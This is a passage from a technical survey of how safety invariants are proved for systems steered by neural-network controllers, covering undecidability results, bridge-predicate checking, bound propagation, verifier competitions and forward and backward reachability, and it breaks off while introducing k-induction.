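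Whether the quadratic test was essential remained open for years, and Monniaux reported in 2022 that several other researchers had also tried and failed to settle the question. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, settled it by replacing the test with a countdown. The program copies t and y into two other variables, s and w, and repeatedly replaces (s, w) with (s − 1, w − s). From (3, 6) this leads to (2, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A point one unit too high, (3, 7), ends at (0, 1), and a point one unit too low, (3, 5), ends at (0, −1). The machine may take its next step only from (0, 0), and a negative result leads to a bad state. Linear arithmetic can therefore replace the quadratic test, and six numerical variables are enough for undecidability. With one variable, a polyhedron is an interval and the question is decidable. The cases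 from two to five variables are still open.

This theorem concerns programs that can branch abruptly. When s is 0, its next value is t + 1, however large that is, but when s is 1, its next value is 0. A ReLU network cannot produce this jump by itself, because its output changes at a limited rate as its input changes. The theorem carries over directly to neural-controlled systems only if the plant can branch this way, and then the network does not need to do anything.

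Finite unions of polyhedra are more flexible than single polyhedra, but Shoham's work shows that they do not remove the problem. Shoham's example program takes a positive whole number x and adds x to a first total x times, giving x². It then adds x to a second total 2x times. The program requires the second total to be twice the first, which it always is. No formula made of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" can serve as the invariant. Such a formula describes finitely many polyhedra, but x has infinitely many even values, so at least two of the states between the loops fall into the same polyhedron, along with the state halfway between them. If these are the states for x = 2, with a first total of 4, and x = 4, with a first total of 16, then the halfway state has x = 3, a first total of 10 and six additions remaining, so the second total will be 18 instead of the required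 20.

To prove undecidability, Shoham ran this program in parallel with a counter machine that stops everything when it halts. If the machine halts after k steps, then for any x above k only the first loop runs. After t steps the first total is t·x, and since t can take only finitely many values, linear formulas can describe every case. If the machine never halts, a version of the halfway argument shows that no linear invariant exists. The combined program is therefore always safe, but it has an invariant in linear integer arithmetic exactly when the machine halts.

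The problem is undecidable even for programs without conditions. Fijalkow and colleagues considered programs that choose freely at each step between two linear maps. They proved that no algorithm can tell whether such a program has an invariant that is a finite union of polyhedra and separates a given start from a given bad point. This holds even when the bad point is some distance away from every reachable point. With a single linear map, the question is decidable, at least for sets that contain their own boundary. The worked example from the last section has two linear rules, so it falls outside this decidable case.

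Padon and colleagues studied languages of logic rather than arithmetic. Their main example is programs that rearrange linked lists, in which each item points to the next. A universal formula makes a claim about all items. An alternation-free formula may combine such claims with claims that certain items exist, as long as neither kind is nested inside the other. For all three combinations below, safety itself is undecidable:

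| Systems | Permitted invariants | Checking a candidate | Deciding whether an invariant exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| linked-list programs | universal | decidable | decidable |
| linked-list programs | alternation-free | decidable | undecidable |
| systems with an unrestricted relation between pairs of items | universal | decidable | undecidable |

In the decidable case, the algorithm starts with the set of all states as its candidate. Whenever it finds a counterexample, it removes that state and every larger structure that contains a copy of it. Joseph Kruskal's tree theorem implies that any infinite sequence of such list structures contains one that fits inside a later one. The algorithm would already have removed the later one, so it must eventually run out of counterexamples. It may still take extremely long, because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time.

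A related limit concerns stability, the requirement that a system settle at a target from every starting point and stay close to it if it starts close. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that stability is undecidable for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. The proof starts from an earlier theorem about systems that apply a linear map and then clip each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLUs can do the clipping, since

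clip(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1,

so a network can reproduce the whole system. In these systems every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 after the first step. Keeping the state within bounds is therefore no protection against undecidability if the numbers have unlimited precision.

Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases at every step until the system reaches its target. Korda's theorem implies that no algorithm can compute, from the network's weights, a polynomial degree at which the search is guaranteed to find a Lyapunov function if the system is stable. The search can still work well on particular systems. Korda's method handled examples with up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers.

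### What stays decidable

Checking a single step is decidable if the plant is linear and the candidate invariant is a finite union of polyhedra. An algorithm then has only finitely many linear cases to examine, so it can always finish, even though the problem is NP-complete for the network alone.

Some searches are also guaranteed to end. Monniaux showed that if the number of faces of a polyhedron is fixed in advance, one can write the three conditions on an invariant as a single statement about the unknown coefficients. For real variables and polynomial rules, an algorithm can decide whether such a statement is true. In the worked example, it could find the values of c for which the set [0, c] is an invariant. The algorithm becomes impractical for larger problems, and if it finds no invariant with ten faces, there may still be one with eleven. Trying every number of faces in turn will find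 a polyhedral invariant if one exists, but otherwise will never end.

Invariants made of linear equations between variables are easier to find. Ranzato (2020), in *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, derived a general condition under which an algorithm can find the smallest invariant in a language, and applied it to linear equations and to statements that a variable has a constant value. A search among linear equations must end because each weakening of a set of equations raises the dimension of its solutions, and with n variables the dimension can rise at most n times. But equations alone cannot express a limit such as "x is at most 3", and most safety requirements for controllers are limits of this kind.

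Systems with finitely many states are decidable too, since a program can try every possibility. Every real controller is such a system, because its computer has finite memory. A network that stores its numbers in 32 bits cannot count without limit, so it cannot imitate a counter machine forever. But three 32-bit numbers already allow 2⁹⁶ states, or about 8 × 10²⁸, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 2.5 trillion years. The obstacle for real controllers is therefore computing time, and a proof has to treat huge numbers of states together. Researchers commonly model the states as real numbers for this purpose, which brings back undecidability.

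### Does undecidability mean that a human is needed?

Padon and colleagues remark that the search for an invariant is often left to people. The theorems do not justify this, because they give people no advantage over programs. Nobody has a method that works for every safe system, and any method precise enough for someone else to follow step by step would be an algorithm. An engineer who had to prove the Goldbach loop safe would face the same mathematical problem as a program. The theorems also do not prevent a program from finding an invariant for a particular system.

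A better reason to involve people is that they may know why a particular system is safe. The designer of a braking controller, for example, would know to try candidate invariants that relate speed to distance. How much this knowledge helps depends on how well programs can guess invariants without it, which is a practical question that undecidability does not settle.

Every sound method therefore has to make some concession. It can restrict its candidates to a language in which the search always ends, but then it will fail on safe systems whose invariants lie outside that language. Or it can accept hints, as does the tool in *Inferring Inductive Invariants from Phase Structures* (2019). The user sketches the phases that a system goes through, and the tool either returns an invariant that fits the sketch, shows that none of the required form exists, or runs forever.

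The remaining option is to give up on some systems, even some that have an invariant in the chosen language. Monniaux shows how erratic this can be with a small program in which a variable i is always 0 or 1. A simple analysis with intervals finds these bounds. After adding a counter j, which has no effect on i, a standard analysis with polyhedra no longer finds that i is at most 1, although a polyhedron could express this bound. A method that always terminates within its own language avoids such surprises, and its negative answers are also informative. Padon and colleagues observed that the systems researchers they worked with were willing to change their programs once a tool could show them clearly why no invariant of the permitted kind existed.

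## How is a proposed invariant checked when the controller is a neural network?

A candidate (an unchecked proposal for an invariant) may come from an engineer, a search program or a guess. Its origin doesn't matter as long as it meets the three conditions. Two of them are usually easy to check, because this only requires comparing the candidate with the initial states and the bad states. If all of these sets are boxes, comparing their edges is enough. The condition that no step leaves the candidate is harder to check, because it involves the network and the plant together.

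### Why the step condition is hard

Zhou and Tripakis write the step condition as a single formula, which in simplified notation is:

Inv and Net and Plant ⇒ Inv′

Net means that u is the network's output in the current state. Plant means that the action u can take the plant from the current state to the next one. A program checks the formula by searching for a state inside the candidate from which the system can move outside it in one step. If no such state exists, the candidate is inductive.

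One option is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a general program that takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. SMT solvers can handle a simple plant but not a neural network, because they lack the specialised methods for ruling out many combinations of active and inactive neurons at once.

Network verifiers have these methods, but in 2023 they often could not express the plant. Zhou and Tripakis tried two ways of including the plant rule x′ = x + 0.1u in a query. They could not state it as a condition on the network's input and output, because verifiers did not accept arithmetic combining the two. They could not turn it into extra network layers either, because the tools did not support the necessary operations, such as adding the network's input to its output. Disturbances were also a problem because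 they give the plant several possible next states, while a network has only one output.

### Splitting the condition in two

Zhou and Tripakis therefore divide the formula at the point where the network's output enters the plant. They introduce a new statement, the bridge predicate, and replace the formula with two smaller conditions:

1. Inv and Net ⇒ Bridge
2. Bridge and Plant ⇒ Inv′

A network verifier can check condition 1 because it doesn't involve the plant, and an SMT solver can check condition 2 because it doesn't involve the network. The method is sound because the two conditions together imply the original formula. For any state in the candidate, condition 1 ensures that the bridge holds for that state and the network's output, and condition 2 then ensures that every next state is also in the candidate.

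Every inductive candidate has a bridge, because "Inv and Net" is itself one. But that bridge is useless in practice because it puts the whole network back into condition 2. A good bridge omits most of the network's detail and keeps just enough to show that the next state is inside Inv.

A bridge that describes only the network's outputs can be too weak, as Zhou and Tripakis show with a counter that should cycle through 0, 1, 2, 3. The state s is a whole number, and the plant resets it to 0 if the network's output is at least 0 and adds 1 otherwise. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 1 when s is 3. The candidate 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive. The strongest bridge over outputs alone is "the output is −1 or 1", which allows the output −1 when s is 3. The next state would then be 4, so condition 2 fails, although the real network never outputs −1 in state 3.

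The bridge has to relate outputs to states. For the counter, the bridge "either s is between 0 and 2 and the output is −1, or s is 3 and the output is 1" satisfies both conditions.

### Building the bridge piece by piece

Zhou and Tripakis construct such bridges automatically. They cover the candidate with pieces p₁, p₂, … and compute bounds ψ₁, ψ₂, … on the network's output in each piece. The bridge is then

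(p₁ and ψ₁) or (p₂ and ψ₂) or …

Condition 1 holds automatically, because every state in the candidate lies in some piece and the network's output there lies within that piece's bounds. The program only has to check condition 2, and it can do this for one piece at a time. It starts with a list that contains the whole candidate as a single piece, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a piece from the list and compute bounds on the network's output there.
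2. Check whether every state in the piece, combined with every output within the bounds, leads to a next state inside the candidate. If so, add the piece and its bounds to the bridge.
3. Otherwise, check whether all these combinations lead outside the candidate. If so, stop and report that the candidate is not inductive.
4. If neither is true, split the piece and put the parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the bridge is complete and the candidate is inductive.

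The simplest way to compute the bounds is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. In the worked example, x′ = x + N(x) and the candidate is [0, 3]. On any piece [a, b] of the candidate, the second neuron outputs zero, so the network's output lies between 1 − 0.5b and 1 − 0.5a. Adding the state gives a next state between a + 1 − 0.5b and b + 1 − 0.5a.

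| Piece | Bounds on the output | Bounds on the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 4 | split |
| [0, 1.5] | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to 2.5 | inside [0, 3] |
| [1.5, 3] | −0.5 to 0.25 | 1 to 3.25 | split |
| [1.5, 2.25] | −0.125 to 0.25 | 1.375 to 2.5 | inside [0, 3] |
| [2.25, 3] | −0.5 to −0.125 | 1.75 to 2.875 | inside [0, 3] |

Two splits are enough, and the bridge has three parts. The true next states from [0, 3] lie between 1 and 2.5. The bounds for the unsplit candidate are much wider because they combine the state 3 with the output 1, which the network gives only at 0. Bounds on smaller pieces include fewer of these impossible combinations. Since the bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, a success at step 2 is always a proof.

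Step 3 is also reliable. Suppose the candidate is [0, 3.8], which is not inductive. On the piece [3.7, 3.8], the output lies between 0.15 and 0.35 and the next state between 3.85 and 4.15. Every state in this piece therefore leaves the candidate in one step, so no bridge exists and the algorithm can stop.

### Why a candidate needs slack at its border

The algorithm can also run forever. In the worked example, the set [0, 2] is an invariant because every state in it leads to a next state between 1 and 2. But the algorithm can never prove this with interval bounds, however often it splits the set.

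The state 2 causes the problem because it steps to itself. On any piece of width w, the interval bounds extend 0.5w beyond the true next states at each end. The piece that contains 2 therefore always has an upper bound of 2 + 0.5w, which is outside the candidate. Halving this piece halves the excess, which is about a millionth after twenty halvings but never reaches zero. Step 3 doesn't end the search either, because the bounds always include some next states inside the candidate.

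The candidate [0, 3] avoids this problem because its next states go no higher than 2.5. This leaves a gap of 0.5 below the upper edge, so any piece of width 1 or less passes the check. A smaller gap requires more splitting. The candidate [0, 2.01] has a gap of 0.005, so the program has to halve the piece at the upper edge eight times. The largest invariant, [0, 3.5], has no gap because 3.5 also steps to itself.

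This distance between the next states and the candidate's border is the candidate's slack. For a deterministic system whose next state varies continuously with the present one, the slack largely determines how the algorithm ends. Suppose that the candidate is a box that includes its edges, that the bounds tighten towards the true values as pieces shrink, and that the algorithm eventually checks every piece. If every step ends strictly inside the box, sufficiently small pieces will all pass. If some step ends outside, a sufficiently small piece around its starting state will land entirely outside, and the algorithm will refute the candidate. The algorithm can run forever only if the candidate is inductive but some step ends exactly on its border.

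Disturbances can prevent the algorithm from refuting a false candidate, because step 3 requires every possible next state to be outside the set. Suppose again that a disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.5 in the worked example. The set [0, 2] is then no longer an invariant, since the system can step from 2 to 2.5. But it can also step from 2 to 1.5, and every other state in the set also has a possible next state inside. No piece ever passes the test in step 3, so the algorithm splits forever without refuting the candidate. A verifier searching for a counterexample would find the failure immediately, because it needs only one possible step that leaves the set.

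### Exact and approximate checkers

An exact checker does not need slack. It treats each combination of active and inactive neurons as a separate linear case. On [0, 2] only one combination occurs, with x′ = 1 + 0.5x, so the checker only has to confirm that 1 + 0.5x never exceeds 2 for x up to 2, which is true. On [0, 3.5] it examines two cases, and again no step leaves the set.

Several network verifiers can analyze a network exactly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, which always reaches a definite answer on ReLU networks if it has enough time, and NNV, which can compute either the exact set of outputs or a larger set that is easier to handle. Exact analysis requires working through a large number of cases.

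The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines both approaches. It bounds each quantity between two linear functions of the input, which preserves much of the relation between state and output that interval arithmetic loses. For a neuron whose input y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, for example, it can use the straight line

ReLU(y) ≤ h·(y − l)/(h − l).

On the candidate [0, 3.5], the second neuron's input x − 3 ranges from −3 to 0.5, so its output is at most x/7. The next state is then at most

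1 + 0.5x + 1.5·x/7 = 1 + 5x/7,

which is exactly 3.5 at the upper edge. The lower bound is 1 + 0.5x, which is never below 1. Linear bounds therefore prove in one step a candidate on which interval arithmetic would never finish. Where they are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases, for instance by treating a neuron as active in one case and inactive in the other.

With a ReLU network and a linear plant, splitting can eventually give an exact answer. A pendulum's motion involves a sine, which no finite number of straight line segments can reproduce exactly, so checkers for such plants usually rely on approximation. Slack at the invariant's border then matters again.

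In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use approximation to check networks that describe the border of a safe set for systems that move continuously rather than in steps. Such a system has no next state to compute, so they check a condition on how the network's value changes as the system moves, which depends on the network's gradient and the plant's dynamics. Earlier methods gave this condition to an SMT solver, which became very slow for larger networks. Vertovec and his co-authors instead bound the gradient and the dynamics with linear functions, and derive a simpler condition that implies the original. Where the simpler condition fails, the original may still hold, so the program divides that region and tries again. They report that this works for larger networks than the SMT-based methods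 can handle.

### The maze experiment

Zhou and Tripakis tested their method on networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional maze. Given the object's position (x, y), the network outputs a pair (a, b), and the plant moves the object to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. It is safe while x stays between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller box, with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. This box contains the initial states and lies within the safe region, so only the step condition needs checking.

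The experiment used nine trained controllers, each with two layers of between 32 and 1,024 neurons, and tested the same candidate invariant on all of them. The SMT solver Z3 had one hour to check the single formula. In the divided method, Z3 checked only the plant's part, while auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds, bounded the network.

| Neurons in each layer | Time for the single formula | Time for the divided method | Splits |
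|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.59 s | 0.73 s | 12 |
| 40 | 113.69 s | 0.70 s | 13 |
| 48 | 410.14 s | 0.52 s | 10 |
| 56 | 1,203.76 s | 0.42 s | 8 |
| 64 | over one hour | 0.76 s | 15 |
| 128 | over one hour | 2.21 s (not inductive) | 64 |
| 256 | over one hour | 1.68 s | 27 |
| 512 | over one hour | 3.04 s | 60 |
| 1,024 | over one hour | 1.94 s | 38 |

The time to check the single formula rises steeply with network size. The divided method's time depends more on the number of splits, which is why the largest network took less time than the one half its size. Part of the speedup comes from using a specialised tool on a graphics processor, but dividing the formula makes it possible to use that tool.

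For the controller with 128 neurons per layer, the algorithm found a part of the candidate invariant from which every step leads outside the candidate. This refutes the candidate but does not show that the controller is unsafe.

In a second version of the maze, a disturbance multiplies each movement by a factor between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and Tripakis trained new controllers for it, and the divided method proved the candidate inductive for all nine, taking at most 5.23 seconds. Checking the single formula took 50 minutes with 48 neurons per layer and timed out for every larger network.

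Zhou and Tripakis also ran NNV and JuliaReach, two tools that compute which states the system can reach within a limited time, on the version without disturbances. Both finished 50 steps within seconds, but NNV could not verify the controllers with 40 and 512 neurons per layer, and JuliaReach could not verify those with 512 and 1,024. The computed sets extended beyond the safe region, even though the invariant proves that no real run leaves it. Their own method also uses approximate bounds, although Zhou and Tripakis describe it as exact by comparison. It has the advantage of bounding only a single step, so errors cannot build up over 50 steps, and splitting reduces the errors that remain.

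The experiment is limited because Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate invariant themselves and the maze has only two state variables. Their program halves a piece along every axis, so each split produces four boxes in the maze. With six state variables, it would produce 64.

### What verifiers can check now

The maze results date from 2023, with a conference version in 2024, and verifiers have since become much better at including the plant. Kaulen and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN supports trigonometric functions and general computation graphs, including residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Zhou and Tripakis lacked this last operation when they tried to combine the maze's plant with the controller.

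Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, therefore give α,β-CROWN the network and the plant as one function from the present state to the next. They use the same box as the set of inputs and the required set of outputs. If the result is "true", the box is inductive. "False" means that some step from inside the box leaves it, and "unknown" means that the check was inconclusive. This method needs no bridge, and it can also handle a bounded disturbance as an additional input to the function.

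An invariant in the original state variables is rarely a box, so Song and colleagues first train another network to change the coordinates so that a box is more likely to be invariant. To leave a margin, they penalise steps during training that end outside a box 0.5% smaller than the one they intend to prove. Their method found and proved an invariant for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum (two state variables), 20 for a pole balanced on a cart (four), and 5 for an aircraft that takes off vertically (six). The controllers have between 24 and 128 neurons.

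The standard language for verification queries has also changed. The old version, VNN-LIB 1.0, assumed a single network with one input and one output, each of which could be a list of numbers. Researchers who needed more had to alter the network. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a controller for taxiing aircraft. The condition to verify related the network's output to its input, so the controller's developers added a connection that copied the input into the output, which let the query refer to both.

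Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that after such changes, the network in the proof is no longer the one that runs on the machine. Their new version of the language allows several networks in one query and arithmetic on their inputs and outputs. One could therefore write the maze's condition directly as a search for a state in the box where x + 0.1a exceeds 0.95, and do the same for the other edges. At the 2026 competition, tools could read most of the benchmarks in the new language, and fell back on the old one when a benchmark contained something they did not support.

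That competition included checks of this kind in a group of benchmarks called cersyve. Their developers combine the plant, the controller and the proposed safe set into a single network, and the verifier has to show that no step leaves the set. The systems have two to six state variables, and the combined networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. These networks are much smaller than the largest image classifier in the same competition, but an invariance query has to cover the whole state space, while an image query usually covers only small changes to one picture.

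Another benchmark tests whether a controller for a simplified quadrotor is stable. The tools α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. NNV and PyRAT found some of the counterexamples but proved nothing. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network and not directly to the original equations.

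Even the best verifiers have trouble with borderline cases because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly. If the output met its own conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had proved the property. On a benchmark about nonlinear cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 queries and found counterexamples to the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned 17 counterexamples. The tools therefore gave contradictory answers to at least one query, yet none lost points, which is what the rules prescribe when a counterexample is within the tolerance.

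## Can a program find the invariant by exploring the states?

A program can sometimes find the invariant by collecting either the states reachable from the initial states or the states from which a bad state is reachable. If the collection stops growing, it yields an invariant or shows that the system is unsafe. With real-valued states, an exact collection often grows forever, so the program has to round it to a larger, simpler set. The rounding must be coarse enough for the search to end, but not so coarse that the set includes states that make the proof fail. Most current tools avoid this problem by stopping after a fixed number of steps, so their proofs cover only those steps.

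### Working forward from the initial states

Forward exploration starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds every state that the system can reach in one more step. If a round adds nothing new, no step leaves the collected set. The set is then an invariant, provided it contains no bad state.

In the worked example, the next state is 1 + 0.5x for x up to 3 and 2x − 3.5 above that. The initial states are [0, 1], and states of 4 or more are bad. The collected set grows from [0, 1] to [0, 1.5], then to [0, 1.75], and after k rounds it is [0, 2 − 2⁻ᵏ]. Every round adds new states, so the exploration never ends, even though the set never grows past 2.

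Replacing the collected set with a larger one can end the search. If the program enlarges [0, 1.5] to [0, 3], it finishes at once, because no step leaves [0, 3]. Widening does this systematically. When a bound moves between rounds, the program pushes it to the next value on a fixed, finite list that ends in infinity. Each bound can move only finitely many times, so the search must end.

The result depends on the list. If the list is 3, 6, 9 and infinity, the program finds [0, 3]. If it is 5, 10 and infinity, the upper bound jumps from 1.5 to 5, so the set contains bad states and the program can only report that it failed to find a proof. Cousot and Halbwachs's heuristics for polyhedra rely on widening, so they can miss an invariant that exists.

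### Rounding that nobody chose

Programs also round because they can rarely compute the next set exactly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the verifier treats the network and the plant as one function, takes a box of states, and returns a box guaranteed to contain every next state. That box becomes the input for the next step. The tutorial suggests using this chain of boxes for safety over a finite horizon.

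Each box carries over the errors of the one before it. Suppose a program explores the worked example with interval arithmetic, which bounds the state and the network's output separately. From [0, 1] it computes [0.5, 2], then [0.5, 2.75], then [0.125, 3.5]. Each box is 50% wider than the last, although the true set halves in width at every step. The fourth box extends to about 5.19, which is a bad state, so the program cannot prove even four steps safe, although the true set after four steps is [1.875, 1.9375].

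*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools for neural controllers often had large errors of this kind. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), the errors still limit the approach to controllers with hundreds of neurons. The motion planners in that paper have millions, so it adds a small tracking controller to steer the robot along the planned path, and verifies that controller instead of the planners.

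### Dividing the states into cells

Another way to force an end is to cut the state space into finitely many cells before the search begins. The program treats each cell as a single abstract state, and draws a step from one cell to another if any state in the first can move into the second. With cells of width 1, the worked example becomes:

| Cell | Next states | Cells the system can enter |
|---|---|---|
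| [0, 1) | [1, 1.5) | [1, 2) |
| [1, 2) | [1.5, 2) | [1, 2) |
| [2, 3) | [2, 2.5) | [2, 3) |
| [3, 4) | [2.5, 4.5) | [2, 3), [3, 4) and the bad states |

The initial states lie in [0, 1) and [1, 2), and no step leads from these two cells to any other. Their union, [0, 2), is therefore an invariant. A border need not fall exactly at 2, since cells of width 1.5 also work and give [0, 3). A single cell [0, 4) is too coarse, because it contains states such as 3.9 that step into a bad state.

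To draw the steps, the program has to bound the network's output over each cell. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training a network that takes the cell's borders as input instead of the exact state, so it outputs the same action everywhere in a cell. In the paper's example of a car on a hill, one cell covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network's action there is to accelerate right, which leads to positions from 0.11 to 0.39 and velocities from 0.015 to 0.025. This box overlaps four cells, so the program draws four steps. A standard model checker can then examine the finite system, and if it checks every reachable cell, the result holds for all time.

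The method applies only to networks trained in this way, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. A hundred intervals per variable give 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. Jin and colleagues found that finer cells improve the controller's performance but make verification require more computation.

### An early proof for unlimited time

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented what they describe as the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a physical system safe for unlimited time. The method explores forward with polyhedra whose faces may point only in directions from a user-chosen list, called the template.

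In each round, the program finds the furthest point that the next states can reach in every direction of the template. It does so with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for maximising a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable that is 0 or 1 records whether each neuron is active. The controllers choose from a short list of actions, so the program computes a separate polyhedron for each action. It then makes two checks:

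- If the polyhedra contain a bad state, it stops without an answer, because the bad state may be a product of the rounding.
- If the newest polyhedra lie inside the union of the earlier ones, that union is an invariant and the system is safe forever.

Otherwise it continues to the next round, possibly forever. It uses no widening, so only the template can make the sequence close.

Their cruise-control problem shows how much depends on the template. A lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Ten times a second, the network makes the rear car either speed up or slow down at 1 metre per second squared. A state is bad if the rear car has reached the lead car.

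Rectangles bound each car's position separately and lose the relation between them, so the computed distance soon falls to zero. Octagons also bound sums and differences of two variables, which keeps the computed distance positive. But both cars drive down the road forever, so every round adds new positions and the exploration never finishes. The template that worked bounds the distance between the cars, the difference in their speeds, the lead car's speed and the rear car's acceleration. It leaves out where on the road the cars are, which doesn't affect whether they collide.

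Bacci and colleagues trained controllers for three problems and allowed 300 seconds for each proof. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball. The last three columns are averages over the successful proofs.

| Problem | Template | Proved safe | Rounds | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
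| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

The paper interprets the drop from 20 to 5 as a loss of safety when the sensors are inexact. But these numbers count only the proofs found within the time limit, so some of the other 17 controllers may also be safe. The proofs for the pole guarantee that it stays within 12 degrees of upright, but they don't limit how far the cart rolls. The template ignores the cart's position for the same reason as on the road.

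Someone has to supply the template before the search can run automatically. One template per problem was enough for many different networks, so this work isn't repeated for each controller, but a person still had to recognize that position doesn't matter.

A follow-up by Bacci and Parker, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used template polyhedra for controllers that choose their actions at random. The method gives an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, so it does not extend the guarantee to all time.

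### Working backward from the bad states

Backward exploration starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds every state that can reach the set in one step. If the set stops growing and contains no initial state, the states outside it form the largest invariant.

In the worked example, the first round adds the states from 3.75 up to 4. The next two rounds extend the collection down to 3.625 and then 3.5625, and after k rounds it contains every state from 3.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ upwards. The lower end approaches 3.5 but never reaches it, so this search doesn't end either. Rounding helps here too. If the program enlarges the collection to all states above 3, no state outside can step into it, and the states outside are again [0, 3].

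When there are disturbances, the program must distinguish states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. In the worked example, with a disturbance of up to 0.5, the system may move from 3.5 up to 4 or down to 3. A safety proof has to collect every state that may reach a bad one, while a proof that the system arrives at a goal can use only states that must arrive there.

Computing backward sets is difficult for neural controllers because the program has to find all inputs for which the network's output leads to the target. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) starts with the whole region in which the system operates and computes a box that contains every state that may reach the target. It repeats the calculation inside that box, where the bounds are tighter, until the box hardly shrinks. For a rotating craft with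 six state variables, this shrank the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

Their strategy, FaBRIC, computes F steps forward from the initial states and B steps backward from the bad ones. If no forward set contains a bad state, and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets, no run reaches a bad state within F + B steps. In the worked example, three forward steps lead to [1.75, 1.875], and three backward steps collect the states from 3.5625 upwards. These sets don't overlap, so the system is safe for six steps, but the calculation doesn't show whether it is safe at the seventh.

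The experiments covered between 10 and 50 steps, of which at most five were backward. For the largest network steering a simple model of a car, FaBRIC took 409 seconds to prove that the car avoids the bad states, compared with 2,928 seconds for forward exploration alone. The speedup was smaller for the rotating craft, where the time fell from 7,223 to 4,182 seconds. On an easy problem with a moving cart, adding the backward steps increased the time from 3.3 to 8.9 seconds. FaBRIC therefore makes some bounded proofs faster, but none of its results hold for all time.

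### Shrinking a region until it is invariant

The backward search can also be done by starting with all safe states and repeatedly deleting those from which a step leaves the remaining set. In the worked example, exact deletion gives [0, 3.75), [0, 3.625) and so on forever. But if the program divides [0, 4) into cells of width 0.25 and deletes a whole cell whenever part of it can leave, it removes [3.75, 4) in the first pass and [3.5, 3.75) in the second. The third pass removes nothing, so [0, 3.5) is an invariant. With cells of width 0.4, the program would stop at [0, 3.2), which is smaller but also an invariant. A search that deletes whole cells always ends because there are finitely many of them. If the cells are too large, it may delete some of the initial states and prove nothing.

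Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, use this idea for a related problem. A set is controlled invariant if every state in it has at least one permitted action that keeps the system inside. Their program looks for one action that keeps a whole box of states inside the current set. If it finds none, it halves the box and tries again, discarding boxes that fail at the smallest permitted size. There are infinitely many possible actions, but the result can change only when an edge of the predicted next box crosses an edge of the current set. The actions therefore fall into finitely many groups, and the program needs to test only one from each.

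The result holds for all time, but it does not show that a given neural controller is safe. The network in this work is part of the plant's model, and the program can choose the actions. A neural controller might choose a different action that takes the system out of the set. Engineers can use such a set to build a safety filter, which replaces any action that would take the system outside it.

A second program marks states from which no choice of actions can keep the system within its limits. Smaller boxes leave fewer states that neither program classifies. Both test problems have two state variables. The first is keeping a car in its lane, and even the finest division took less than four seconds. The second is steering through a turbulent flow, described by a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. Making the boxes four times narrower raised the time for this problem from 80 seconds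 to 2,056. In both cases the guarantee applies to the learned model, which differs slightly from the equations it imitates. Ye and colleagues leave such uncertainty to future work.

### K-induction

K-induction avoids computing sets altogether. For a chosen number k, a verifier answers two questions:

1. Can a run from an initial state reach a bad state among its first k states?
2. Can k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, be followed by a bad state?

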